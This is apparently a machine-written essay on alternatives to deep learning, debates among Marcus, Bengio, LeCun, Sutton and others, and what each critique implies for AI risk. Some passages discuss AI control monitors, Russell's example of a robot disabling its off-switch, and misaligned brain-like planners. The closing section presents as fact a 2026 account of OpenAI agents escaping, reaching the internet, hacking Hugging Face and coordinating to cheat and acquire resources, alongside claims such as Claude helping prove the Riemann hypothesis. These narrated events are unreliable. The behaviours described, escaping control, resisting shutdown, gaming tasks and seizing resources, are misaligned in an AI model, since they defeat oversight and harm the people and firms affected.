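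The method also works when the ordinary gradient is useless. Suppose the score is 1 if the weight is above 1 and 0 otherwise. At a weight of 0, a tiny change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero. But with σ = 1, about 16% of the random copies have a weight above 1 and score 1, and the average slope is 0.24. Evolution strategies can therefore optimise a score that changes in jumps, such as whether an answer is right. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses them to train a model on the relationship between its answer to a question and its separate response about that answer. Standard backpropagation on individual examples can't do this.

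#### Is this gradient-free?

Evolution strategies train a network without differentiating it, so they don't need backpropagation, but they still estimate the gradient of the smoothed score and move the weights a small step along it. Sarkar and colleagues prove that if σ, the size of the random changes to the weights, shrinks faster than 1/√d, where d is the number of weights, the estimate approaches the ordinary gradient as the network grows. In that case, evolution strategies are a way of doing gradient descent that takes more computation than backpropagation. With larger random changes, the update can include information that the gradient lacks, but it can also become unstable.

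Some other evolutionary methods fit the label "gradient-free" better. In Picbreeder, for instance, people picked the variants they liked, with no estimate of a gradient. AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, evolves programs instead of weights, but it uses a gradient-trained language model to propose the changes.

Several objections to gradient descent apply to evolution strategies too. On the parity task, networks that are nearly right score no better than ones that guess, so comparing the scores of slightly different networks gives almost no information about which is closer to right. Training a network on a second task can also overwrite what it learned from the first.

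#### Results on language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used the method to fine-tune all the weights of seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, an arithmetic game, every model scored higher with evolution strategies than with either of two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Qwen-2.5-3B rose from 10.0% to 60.5% with evolution strategies, but reached only 32.5% with the better reinforcement-learning method. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 61.2% with evolution strategies and 51.3% with reinforcement learning. Each step needed only 30 altered copies of the model, which is surprising for models with billions of weights. A plausible explanation is that earlier training by backpropagation had already brought the weights close to many good solutions.

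Evolution strategies may outperform reinforcement learning only on certain models and tasks. Sarkar and colleagues also got better results with evolution strategies on Countdown, using a recurrent language model, but the two methods did about equally well when they fine-tuned Qwen transformers. They then tuned a recurrent model with 14 billion parameters on mathematics. Its accuracy rose from 7% to 33% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but only from 11% to 13% on another contest. They did not compare these results with reinforcement learning, which would have needed too much memory at this size. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) argues that evolution strategies can also widen the range of problems a model solves when it has several attempts.

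Training a language model from scratch is a much harder test, because the random changes have no earlier learning to build on. Sarkar and colleagues did this with a small recurrent network whose weights were whole numbers, which makes it unsuitable for ordinary backpropagation. With 1,048,576 altered copies per step, its error on new text fell to 3.40 bits per byte. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same amount of text per step, reached an error of 3.58.

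Evolution used about 180 times as much computing time to reach that result. The comparison also favoured evolution, because the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the improved versions that developers normally use. Both models were poor, since an ordinary file-compression program can shrink English text to roughly three bits per byte. The experiment shows that training a language model doesn't require backpropagation, but it doesn't show that anyone could train a useful one this way with a feasible amount of computing.

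Testing altered copies of the network takes so much computation because each copy's score is a single number that reflects the combined effect of changing all the weights. Backpropagation computes the slope for every weight at once, using about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

### Local learning rules

Other researchers want each part of a network to learn from nearby information, partly because brains seem to have no way of sending exact error signals back through every layer. In predictive coding, each layer predicts the activity of a neighbouring layer. The network first adjusts its activity to reduce the prediction errors, and each weight then changes according to the error and activity in the units it connects. In Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, proposed in 2022, each layer learns to respond strongly to real data and weakly to fake data, so no error has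 to travel back from the output.

These rules usually still follow gradients, but the error is measured within a layer or between neighbouring layers. Under some conditions, predictive coding makes nearly the same weight changes as backpropagation. Both methods perform nearly as well as backpropagation on simple tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. In 2025, Francesco Innocenti and colleagues used predictive coding to train networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple classification tasks. Neither method has produced a language model that competes with those trained by backpropagation.

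### How the approaches compare

| Approach | Neural network? | Use of gradients | Notable result | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | no | none | 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public tasks | small programs for grid puzzles |
| DreamCoder | yes, to guide the search | train the guide | 79.6% of text-editing problems | small programs in eight domains |
| Schema | yes, to write programs | train the language model | 95% to 99% on ARC-AGI-3's public games | the largest language models |
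| Lake's character model | no | at most in fitting strokes to an image | 3.3% error from one example | handwritten characters |
| AXIOM | no | none | clear wins on four of ten simple games | up to 1.6 million parameters |
| Evolution strategies, fine-tuning | yes | estimated from scores, after pretraining by backpropagation | from 7% to 33% on AIME 2025 | 14 billion parameters |
| Evolution strategies, from scratch | yes | estimated from scores | 3.40 bits per byte of text | six layers |
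| Predictive coding and forward-forward | yes | usually local | close to backpropagation on simple images | over 100 layers, on simple tasks |

The systems with no gradient-trained part all work in narrow domains, and people built much of the relevant knowledge into most of these systems, such as what a pen stroke or a moving object is. Part of the performance gap may reflect a difference in effort. Companies have spent many billions of dollars training networks by backpropagation, and nobody is known to have spent nearly as much on a rival method. Low scores from small systems are therefore weak evidence about what these methods could eventually do.

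AXIOM is designed to learn unfamiliar games from little experience, so ARC-AGI-3 would be a good test for it. The benchmark's games have simple graphics and discrete moves, AXIOM's developers didn't make them, and both people and language models have already played them.

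## In which public debates did the two sides mean different things?

Whether evolution strategies or program synthesis count as alternatives to deep learning depends on what "deep learning" covers. In 2019, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio argued about what the term covers. In three later disputes, over scaling, video and learning from experience, the two sides also often meant different systems or tasks.

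### Marcus and Bengio on what deep learning is

Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on neural networks, debated Marcus in Montreal on December 23, 2019. *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (Smith, 2020) reports that they found common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, but differed over terminology and history.

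They went on arguing in writing about terminology. *The Best Way Forward For AI*, the debate's web page, lists five posts by the two men between December 26 and January 1. Marcus titled one of his "A research program is not a set of techniques". People can test whether a set of techniques, such as training many-layered networks by backpropagation, can do a given task. But if deep learning is a research programme, researchers can replace any technique that fails and still call the result deep learning.

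On December 27, Bengio posted his own definition of deep learning: building learning machines, inspired by the brain's networks of neurons, that discover useful internal representations by composing learned functions. This definition doesn't require gradients, so an evolved network like those in Picbreeder could arguably qualify. Marcus later told MIT Technology Review that in the debate Bengio had reduced deep learning's commitments to one, "that it be neurologically based". But *Deep Learning for AI*, a 2021 paper by Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, described deep learning as learning connection strengths by following the gradient of an objective, which limits the term to gradient-trained networks.

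Marcus was criticising the techniques of the time. His examples in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) come from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. When a prompt described six frogs on a log, with two leaving and three joining, GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. Marcus liked Bengio's ideas for getting networks to extract causes and reusable modules, but wrote, "I don't think they will suffice". Bengio was defending what deep learning could become. He had already acknowledged that current methods were weak outside their training conditions, so he and Marcus largely agreed about the systems that existed.

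Marcus and Bengio did disagree about how much researchers should build in by hand. By Marcus's account, Bengio was happy to build in convolution, which applies the same weights across a whole image, because it takes only three lines of code, but he was wary of building in much more. Marcus wanted systems to start with substantial knowledge and to reason over structured models of the world. He predicted that systems without such models "will forever resemble GPT-2", meaning that they would get some things right but never be dependable.

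Today's language models are far more dependable than GPT-2, and as far as outsiders know, nobody built a structured model of the world into them. Othello-GPT learned to represent a board from lists of moves alone. Both facts favour Bengio, but Marcus can point out that the best models still answer some easy questions inconsistently.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

In his Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), Marcus made two claims that people often conflate. The first, about the near future, was that making language models larger might already be bringing diminishing returns and was starting to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. The second was that the best way to reach general intelligence is to combine deep learning with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules and variables as ordinary software does.

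His evidence included a test of GPT-3, the leading language model of the time. Marcus and a colleague described someone adding a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drank the mixture and died. He also cited a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon for each game. A program made only of handwritten rules beat the best deep-learning entry three to one.

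In the essay, Marcus argued mainly with Hinton, who had said in 2020 that "deep learning is going to be able to do everything". Hinton added in the same interview that this would take several conceptual breakthroughs, so he was not defending scale alone. Marcus did not reject deep learning as a component.

GPT-4 came out a year after the essay, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter argued that it was a significant advance over GPT-3, contrary to the essay's title. Marcus has maintained that the dispute was about AGI, telling Communications of the ACM that the essay "was about why scaling wouldn't get us to AGI". He stood by its concerns in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*.

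GPT-4 was not AGI, so it does not refute the claim about AGI. But it is strong evidence against a wall in 2022, as is nearly everything language models have done since. The claim about a wall is the part of the essay that has held up worst. Marcus had hedged it with "may" and "perhaps", but his later description of the essay leaves it out.

The two sides still disagree about whether developers have to build in symbol manipulation or a network can learn it. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. Those results count against the view that a network needs a separate symbolic system to reason carefully about mathematics. They don't show that larger models alone would have been enough, because the developers had also trained them with rewards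 for correct reasoning.

### LeCun and Brown on predicting tokens

LeCun debated Adam Brown, a physicist at Google DeepMind, in late 2025. LeCun mainly criticised the prediction of discrete tokens. According to The Decoder, he accepted that LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form but repeated his objection that token prediction doesn't work for video.

Brown defended large neural networks trained to predict the next token. He compared them to biological evolution, in which a simple rule, leaving more offspring, produced very complex organisms. He pointed out that current models can solve Olympiad problems that were not in their training data. Researchers who looked inside such models had also found what seem to be pathways for doing mathematics that nobody programmed. Brown saw no sign that progress was levelling off.

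Neither man's evidence contradicts the other's main point, because a model could prove every theorem mathematicians care about and still be unable to load a dishwasher. Success at Olympiad problems is little evidence of whether a model can predict video, and trouble with video doesn't imply that progress in mathematics will stop.

Brown's comparison with evolution also doesn't favour tokens over LeCun's alternative, because a JEPA is another large network with a simple objective, and complex abilities could emerge from it in the same way. Their real disagreement is over whether the abilities a network gains by predicting tokens will extend to the physical world. Brown's Olympiad example would be evidence about this only if skill at mathematics usually came with physical skill, and in machines it has not so far.

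### Sutton and Patel on learning from people

Richard Sutton raised a different objection in Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, where he said that LLMs are about "mimicking people". A text shows what a person did in some situation, but a model trained to continue the text doesn't act and learn from the result. Sutton argued that such a model has no goal, so there is no right thing for it to say and nothing to check its knowledge against. His objection applies to any system that learns by imitation, whatever its architecture and however it generates output.

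Patel argued that imitation is a good place to start, because a model trained on a lot of text will get some answers right, and developers can then reward those answers. He agreed that most computation in future will go into learning from experience.

Patel and Sutton spent much of the interview disagreeing about what words meant. Patel said that a language model has a goal, predicting the next token, and Sutton replied that a prediction which changes nothing in the world isn't a goal. Patel pointed out that a model can say how a user is likely to respond, but Sutton didn't count this as a prediction, because the model's weights stay the same if the user does something else. They also thought about intelligence differently. Patel wanted to explain how people reach the moon and make semiconductors, while Sutton thought that understanding a squirrel would take us nearly all the way to understanding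 intelligence. One commenter on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* blames much of the confusion on how late this difference came out.

When Patel raised the Olympiad results, Sutton answered that "the math problems are different". A system working on a proof has a clear goal and can calculate the consequences of each step, whereas a system acting in the world has to learn the consequences of its actions. Sutton had exempted mathematics a year before Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof doesn't count against him.

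#### What they still disagree about

Patel (2025), in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, compared two of DeepMind's Go programs. AlphaGo learned first from human games and became better than any person. AlphaZero learned only by playing itself, used much more computation, and became better still. Patel concluded that the best AI will probably need no human data to start from, but that the first AGI may well use it. He expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors of the kind Sutton proposes.

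Sutton had told Patel that starting with human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but that in practice it always has been, because researchers become attached to it. They disagree here about what researchers will do. If an LLM reached AGI first and a system like AlphaZero later overtook it, Patel would be right, and Sutton would also be right about which method wins in the end.

They also disagree about whether an LLM can learn on the job. Patel estimates that a model rewarded only for the final result learns about one bit per attempt, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. An attempt may be 20,000 tokens long, and next-token training would give an error signal at every token. Sutton answered that an agent should learn mostly from what it observes and only a little from reward. Patel suggested letting a model decide when to fine-tune itself on new material, but said he didn't know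 how well this would work.

Sutton has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed said that they accept any amount of training before release and object only to stopping it at that point. They would still have to train a new model from scratch. In ordinary gradient descent, developers set the size of the training step, but Oak Lab wants the system to learn a separate step size for every weight. Most weights would barely change when the model learned something new, which should prevent forgetting. A language model trained this way seems compatible with Javed's position. Sutton's 2025 remark to Patel that LLMs were "starting in the wrong place" is harder to reconcile with such a model.

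Sutton's broadest claim in the 2025 interview was that "gradient descent will not make you generalize well". He said that when networks do generalise, it is because people have adjusted them until they do. This criticism applies to every gradient-trained network, including the ones he is building, since Oak Lab's method is based on continual backpropagation. Patel replied that coding models have been getting better at choosing designs that programmers like. Sutton could credit that to the programmers who trained them, so the example doesn't settle whether gradient descent itself makes networks generalise well.

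In 2026 Sutton also said that AI has no examples of learning a model of the world and then planning with it, though he half expected someone to name one. The robot-arm planner V-JEPA 2-AC is an example. Javed made the more careful claim that no system yet plans with abstractions it discovered for itself, such as an athlete's private names for parts of a movement.

### How LeCun's stated target has changed

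LeCun has criticised both how language models generate text and their lack of knowledge about the physical world. The table shows how these two objections appear in some of his main statements.

| Date | Occasion | Writing and reasoning | Physical world and continuous data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Turing lecture with Bengio and Hinton | deliberate reasoning is a challenge for deep learning | nobody can properly represent the possible continuations of a video |
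| June 2022 | position paper proposing JEPA | current models reason only in limited ways | tokens suit text better than video |
| March 2023 | debate at New York University | errors grow exponentially with length | language models need sensory input |
| March 2024 | interview with Lex Fridman | the same error argument, and LLMs "can't really reason" | text carries too little information |
| September 2025 | seminar at New York University | the same error argument, "not fixable" without a major redesign | a child sees far more data than text provides |
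| Late 2025 | debate with Brown | LLMs have superhuman knowledge in text form | predicting tokens fails on video |
| October 2026 | speech in Seoul | LLMs do very well at coding and mathematics | most information about the real world is much harder to predict than language |

LeCun may have narrowed his criticism to the physical world once language models became good at long, exact work, or it may have been about that all along.

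The dates support the second reading on one point. He didn't invent the argument about video to replace a failed one, because that argument goes back at least to Bengio and colleagues' 2021 lecture, before ChatGPT existed, and the argument about growing errors came later.

But he did change his assessment of what language models can do. In 2024 he said that an intelligent system needs to understand the physical world, have lasting memory, reason and plan. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him as saying that LLMs do none of these, or only "in a very primitive way". By October 2026, according to ifeng, he said that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics. Excelling at mathematics requires reasoning, at least in one ordinary sense of the word.

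His position changed less than it first appears. In the 2024 interview he had already said that computers find chess and integrals easy and that LLMs can pass the bar exam, so he did not think LLMs were useless at symbolic work. He had also called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". His wording in Seoul may also have been more guarded than in ifeng's article, which is a Chinese summary of a Korean newspaper's report.

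LeCun does not appear to have withdrawn the error formula, which is hard to reconcile with praise for coding and mathematics, because both often require long outputs that one mistake can ruin.

He has kept his objection about physical data throughout, but has narrowed his objection about writing and reasoning without acknowledging the change. The Riemann proof is evidence against what he said from 2023 to 2025 about long answers, but not against what he said in Seoul, where he had already made an exception for mathematics.

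In ZDNET's *AI critic Gary Marcus*, Marcus claimed that LeCun was "finally coming around to the things I said years ago". They agree that larger language models won't be enough, but Marcus wants to bring back symbol manipulation. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton ended a 2015 article in *Nature* by calling for neural networks to replace it, and LeCun's remedy is still a network that learns its own representations.

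### Do defenders claim too much credit?

Defenders of deep learning can also credit a network with what a larger system did. In October 2019, OpenAI showed a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. A network trained by reinforcement learning moved the fingers, but Kociemba's algorithm, a conventional program, worked out which faces to turn. *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, a newsletter article on the feud before the 2019 debate, reports that Marcus pointed this out and others replied that the robot could have learned that part too with more training. Perhaps it could, but the demonstration showed only that a network can control a robot hand.

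Brown's use of the Olympiad results has a milder version of this problem. He cited them in defence of a simple mechanism, next-token prediction. According to Patel's fuller description of the training, developers began with next-token prediction and then used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The results are a success for language models, and for transformers if those models are transformers, but they don't show what next-token prediction would have achieved alone.

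Likewise, a defender who cites the Riemann proof should credit the whole system, including the proof checker and the mathematician.

Marcus also benefits from a loose definition, because he uses "hybrid" so broadly that a forecast that hybrids will win is very hard to disprove. He counts AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a network with a conventional search through possible moves, and AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because its designers built in ways of representing three-dimensional structure. By that standard, Claude with a proof checker and a chatbot with a calculator are also hybrids. Marcus himself notes that nearly all software manipulates symbols, so almost any useful AI product will contain some symbol manipulation.

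Bengio's definition has the opposite problem. If deep learning includes whatever its researchers adopt next, Hinton's statement that it will be able to do everything could never turn out to be false. A prediction about a named technique by a named date is much easier to check, and Hinton made one in 2016. He said that deep learning would read medical images better than radiologists within five years, and that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Marcus replied in 2022 that not one radiologist had been replaced. This is a good answer to the advice about training but a weaker one to the prediction, because radiologists do more than read images, and a program could read images better than they do without replacing them.

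## What does each critique, if right, imply about AI risk?

In his debate with Brown, LeCun drew a reassuring conclusion from his criticism of language models. According to The Decoder, he argued that AI becomes dangerous only if it is autonomous, and that LLMs pose no existential threat at present because they can't truly plan. A broader version of this argument holds that if today's AI is a dead end, nobody needs to worry much about advanced AI for now. A critique of today's AI can't establish that by itself. The argument needs three premises:

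1. No system in the criticised class will become a dangerous general agent, meaning one that can pursue goals in many domains well enough to overcome people's attempts to stop it.
2. No system outside the class will become one soon.
3. Systems in the class will not cause a catastrophe in some other way.

The critiques bear mainly on the first premise, and some of them give it only weak support. Most critics deny that LLMs will match people at everything, but an agent could be dangerous without being able to do physical tasks such as loading a dishwasher. LeCun's narrower criticism of 2026, which is mainly about the physical world, is easier to defend than his earlier one but less reassuring, because breaking into computers and deceiving people don't require physical skills.

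### Narrow and wide critiques

Suppose someone assigns these probabilities to the next 15 years. The numbers are invented.

| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| Some transformer becomes a dangerous general agent | 0.40 |
| No transformer does, but another gradient-trained network does | 0.20 |
| No gradient-trained network does, but some other AI does | 0.05 |
| No AI does | 0.35 |

There is a 60% chance that no transformer will become such an agent, a 40% chance that no gradient-trained network will, and a 35% chance that no AI will. If a critic of transformers is right, other gradient-trained networks might still become such agents, so the chance that no AI does is only 0.35/0.60, or 58%. If a critic of all gradient-trained networks is right, the chance is 0.35/0.40, or 88%.

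| | Critique of transformers | Critique of gradient-trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the critique is right | 60% | 40% |
| Chance that nothing else gets there, if it is right | 58% | 88% |
| Chance of both | 35% | 35% |

The last row is the same for both critiques, and would be with any other starting numbers. The first two premises together mean that no AI of any kind will soon become a dangerous general agent, and the probability of that doesn't depend on how AI systems are divided into classes. Blaming gradient descent instead of transformers is therefore no reason to think the risk is lower. Only evidence about what AI systems can do should change the 35%.

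A catastrophe could also happen without a general agent, which lowers the figure further. If there is a 90% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, the 35% becomes about 32%. A narrow critique also leaves some of these catastrophes possible. Suppose a diffusion language model helped someone build a weapon. A critique of autoregressive models wouldn't cover it, and the model wouldn't be a general agent, so none of the three premises would rule this out.

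Some critics claim only that LLMs "will not be what gets there". That offers almost no reassurance about AI risk, because another kind of system could still get there next year. LeCun is trying to build one, so to be consistent, his optimism has to rest on the successor to LLMs being safe rather than on nobody succeeding.

### How much time would each critique buy?

A critique can be right and still buy little time if a replacement already exists. Suppose autoregressive models turn out to have a ceiling and diffusion language models don't. The studies of training costs found that diffusion models need roughly 3 to 16 times as much computation to do equally well. The delay is then the time it takes for training computation to grow by that factor, H:

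delay in years = ln H / ln g

Here g is the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts g at 5 for leading language models since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6. With g = 5, a 16-fold handicap equals ln 16 / ln 5 ≈ 1.7 years of growth.

| Yearly growth in training computation | Delay from a 3-fold handicap | Delay from a 16-fold handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 7 months | 19 months |
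| 5-fold | 8 months | 21 months |
| 4-fold | 10 months | 24 months |
| 2.5-fold | 14 months | 36 months |

The last row uses the growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter. The top labs have been expanding faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total production once that share is large. Training runs have also been getting longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach this limit around 2027.

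Most of the growth comes from spending more money. If budgets stopped growing, developers would have to wait for cheaper chips, whose performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year. A 16-fold handicap would then take about seven years to make up, and a 3-fold handicap nearly three years. If language models visibly hit a limit, investors might cut budgets, or they might fund whoever offered a replacement.

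These are rough estimates. Training the largest models in the diffusion studies took about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took more than a million times as many. Nobody knows whether the handicap stays the same at that scale.

The other critiques are harder to convert into months.

| What the critic blames | Closest replacement | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
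| Writing one token at a time | diffusion language models | 8 to 21 months at current growth |
| The transformer | state-space and recurrent models | unknown, perhaps short |
| Training only on text | models that also train on images and video | none, since the leading models already do |
| Predicting tokens or pixels | JEPA | unknown, since no JEPA has general abilities yet |
| Gradient descent | no general system | until someone has the right idea |

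What a critique of the transformer implies about AI risk depends on how much of the architecture the critic blames. Hybrids with only a few attention layers already do well, but they might have the same limits as transformers if attention itself is the problem. The shortage of robot data could cause a longer delay than any flaw in architecture, because faster chips don't relieve it, though simulation may help.

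Evolution strategies used about 180 times as much computing time as backpropagation to train a small language model. By the same formula, that corresponds to a delay of a little over three years. But evolution strategies probably share several of the faults that critics find in gradient descent, so this is a poor estimate of the delay if the widest critique is right. If gradient-trained networks as a whole can't become dangerous general agents, the delay depends on a discovery, and growth in computing is little help in predicting when someone will make it.

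### What would a successor inherit?

A new method could start with far more computing power than deep learning had when it took off in 2012. The computation behind leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, but someone who found a better method in 2030 could run it in existing data centres. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power is probably outside the top labs, and that companies' spending on AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year. The $1 billion that AMI Labs reportedly raised is about a thousandth of that.

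How much a successor can use of what the AI industry has already built depends on how different it is from today's systems. A JEPA could use nearly everything, including the staff, since people who know how to train one large network can mostly train another. A program-synthesis system without a neural network would benefit less, because it spends its time on discrete search, for which current AI chips may be a poor fit. A wide critique is therefore more reassuring than a narrow one, both because it rules out more systems and because the remaining successors can use less of what the industry has built.

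#### Do current models speed up the search?

Current models can help with AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much of this research AI performs. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously, but it was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of it.

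If the 26% were a share of working time, Claude's part took no time, and the other 74% took as long as before, the search for a successor would go 1/0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as fast. A ten-year search would then take 7.4 years. At 90%, the search would go ten times as fast and take one year. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead, or smaller, because people need time to supervise it and experiments have to wait for chips.

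Claude's ratings of its own contribution need an outside check, but outsiders can see little of the evidence. METR, which evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

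METR has become less confident that automated research is far off. In May, METR (2026) judged the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low, though it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called the risk from Anthropic's July models low and considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

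Most of the research at Anthropic improves language models, and skill at that may not help anyone find an alternative to them. If Chollet is right that curve fitting copes badly with novelty, Claude will be most useful for the routine parts of the search for one, such as writing code and running experiments. That help could still matter, because testing an idea like JEPA involves a lot of routine work. Language models could therefore hasten a successor capable of general intelligence, even if they can't reach it themselves. This makes it harder to believe both that LLMs excel at coding and mathematics and that no replacement is close.

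### Would a successor be safer?

People have some experience with the safety of language models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger (evhub), who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that most current LLMs seemed "pretty well aligned" to him, though he remained very worried about future systems. LLMs learn from human writing, so they pick up human ways of explaining and justifying actions, and people can read much of their reasoning. Latent reasoning would remove this written reasoning.

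#### LeCun's objective-driven AI

LeCun thinks his kind of successor would be safer than an LLM. An objective-driven system plans as V-JEPA 2-AC does, by minimising a predicted cost, but its designers also build guardrails into that cost. LeCun compares these to the social inhibitions that evolution gave people. In simplified form, the system looks for the actions that minimise

task cost + λ × (guardrail violations in the predicted future)

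where λ is a large number. Suppose a robot can bring a hot drink by a two-minute route that passes close to a child, or by a five-minute route that doesn't. If passing the child counts as one violation and λ is 100, the costs are 102 and 5, so the robot takes the longer way. An LLM has no such step. Training makes harmful output less likely, but nothing in the model compares the consequences of different answers with an explicit rule before it writes one. In LeCun's design, the rule applies to every decision, and engineers can inspect it.

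One weakness is that the guardrail applies to the predicted future, not the real one. If the world model doesn't predict a child behind the door, the predicted violation is zero and the robot takes the short route. The more plans the system searches, the more likely it is to find an unsafe one that the guardrail misses. Suppose the guardrail catches 99.9% of unsafe plans and the system evaluates 10,000 of them. About ten will pass, and if one of those also scores best on the task, the system will choose it.

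It is also hard to write an objective that covers everything that matters. In an online debate with LeCun in 2019, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch it off on the way, disabling the switch makes success slightly more likely, so a good planner will do that even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would leave out safeguards, and that designers could add terms to the objective whenever they saw unforeseen bad behaviour. A rule against touching the switch would block that plan, but the robot could still lock the door or talk the person out of switching it off. Adding terms later works only while the system is too weak to prevent the change.

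In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes raised a related objection to LeCun's 2022 position paper. LeCun suggests giving the system fixed drives, such as a reward for perceiving joy in people nearby, along with a trained part that learns to predict future cost. Byrnes pointed out that such a system could find a way to make people look happy without serving their real interests. The trained part may also generalise in ways that the designers didn't intend. He concluded that LeCun's plan has an unsolved alignment problem, because nobody knows which drives would reliably produce a system that pursues the goals its designers intended.

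LeCun could fairly answer that language models have the same problem in a less visible form, since nobody can read an LLM's goals off its weights. But developers can also put guardrails around an LLM. Anthropic, for instance, has a monitor that checks its agents' actions before they happen. IT之家 reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions in August. V-JEPA 2-AC can plan how to move cups, but nobody has yet tested built-in guardrails on a planner strong enough to look for ways around them.

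#### Byrnes's brain-like successor

Byrnes agrees with critics that language models will not lead to the most powerful kinds of AI, and this makes him more worried about AI risk. In *Foom & Doom*, a two-part essay from 2025, he expects those kinds of AI to come from a different system that learns and plans roughly as the human brain does. He thinks the brain's learning method has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet. Once someone has a version that does anything impressive, he guesses that reaching superintelligence may take only 0 to 30 more person-years of work and far less computing power than today's largest training runs use. Thirty people could do that work within a year, so regulators would have little time to react, and the low computing needs mean many groups could afford to try.

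Byrnes also expects such a system to be harder to align. A language model gets most of its behaviour from imitating people, so it tends to act in recognisably human ways. A brain-like system would learn from rewards and choose plans for their consequences. Byrnes expects it to treat people's wishes as obstacles or tools unless its designers find the right reward function. He thinks people's kindness comes from innate drives that nobody knows how to write as code.

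The brain is a general learner that runs on about 20 watts and learns from a few years of experience, which is some evidence for Byrnes's view. It doesn't show that the learning method is simple or that researchers are close to finding it. AI progress over the past decade has come largely from scale and many small improvements, and the estimate of 30 person-years is a guess. But even a modest probability that Byrnes is right weakens the argument that there is little to fear if LLMs are a dead end. With the invented numbers above, accepting a critique of transformers left a 42% chance that something else would become a dangerous general agent. Someone who finds Byrnes persuasive should raise that figure and expect less warning.

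LeCun and Byrnes both expect the successor to today's AI to have an explicit objective and to plan. LeCun would put safeguards in that objective, while Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows what to put in it.

### Can systems that fall short still do great harm?

Even if every critique is right, today's systems might do serious harm without becoming general agents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed this risk for the company's own models. Its argument on misalignment starts from the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and it lists as a limitation that they may have more than the company believes. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

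Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the report.

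Their reasoning partly supports the critics, since limited ability seems to be what keeps these models from doing catastrophic harm. But that reassurance is temporary. It applies to models from July, and Anthropic released stronger ones in November. For the reassurance to last, a critique would have to show that models will never get good enough at the abilities that matter here, such as hacking and hiding what they are doing. No critique has shown that, and the remaining failures on visual puzzles and robot tasks have little to do with those abilities.

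#### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 show what current agents do when safeguards fail or are missing. The most serious involved OpenAI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) dates the first escapes inside the company to May. The agents soon reached the internet, and in July they began hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Yudkowsky and colleagues, who consider AI an extreme danger, say that groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. METR investigated, and its president testified at a Senate hearing on rogue AI in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

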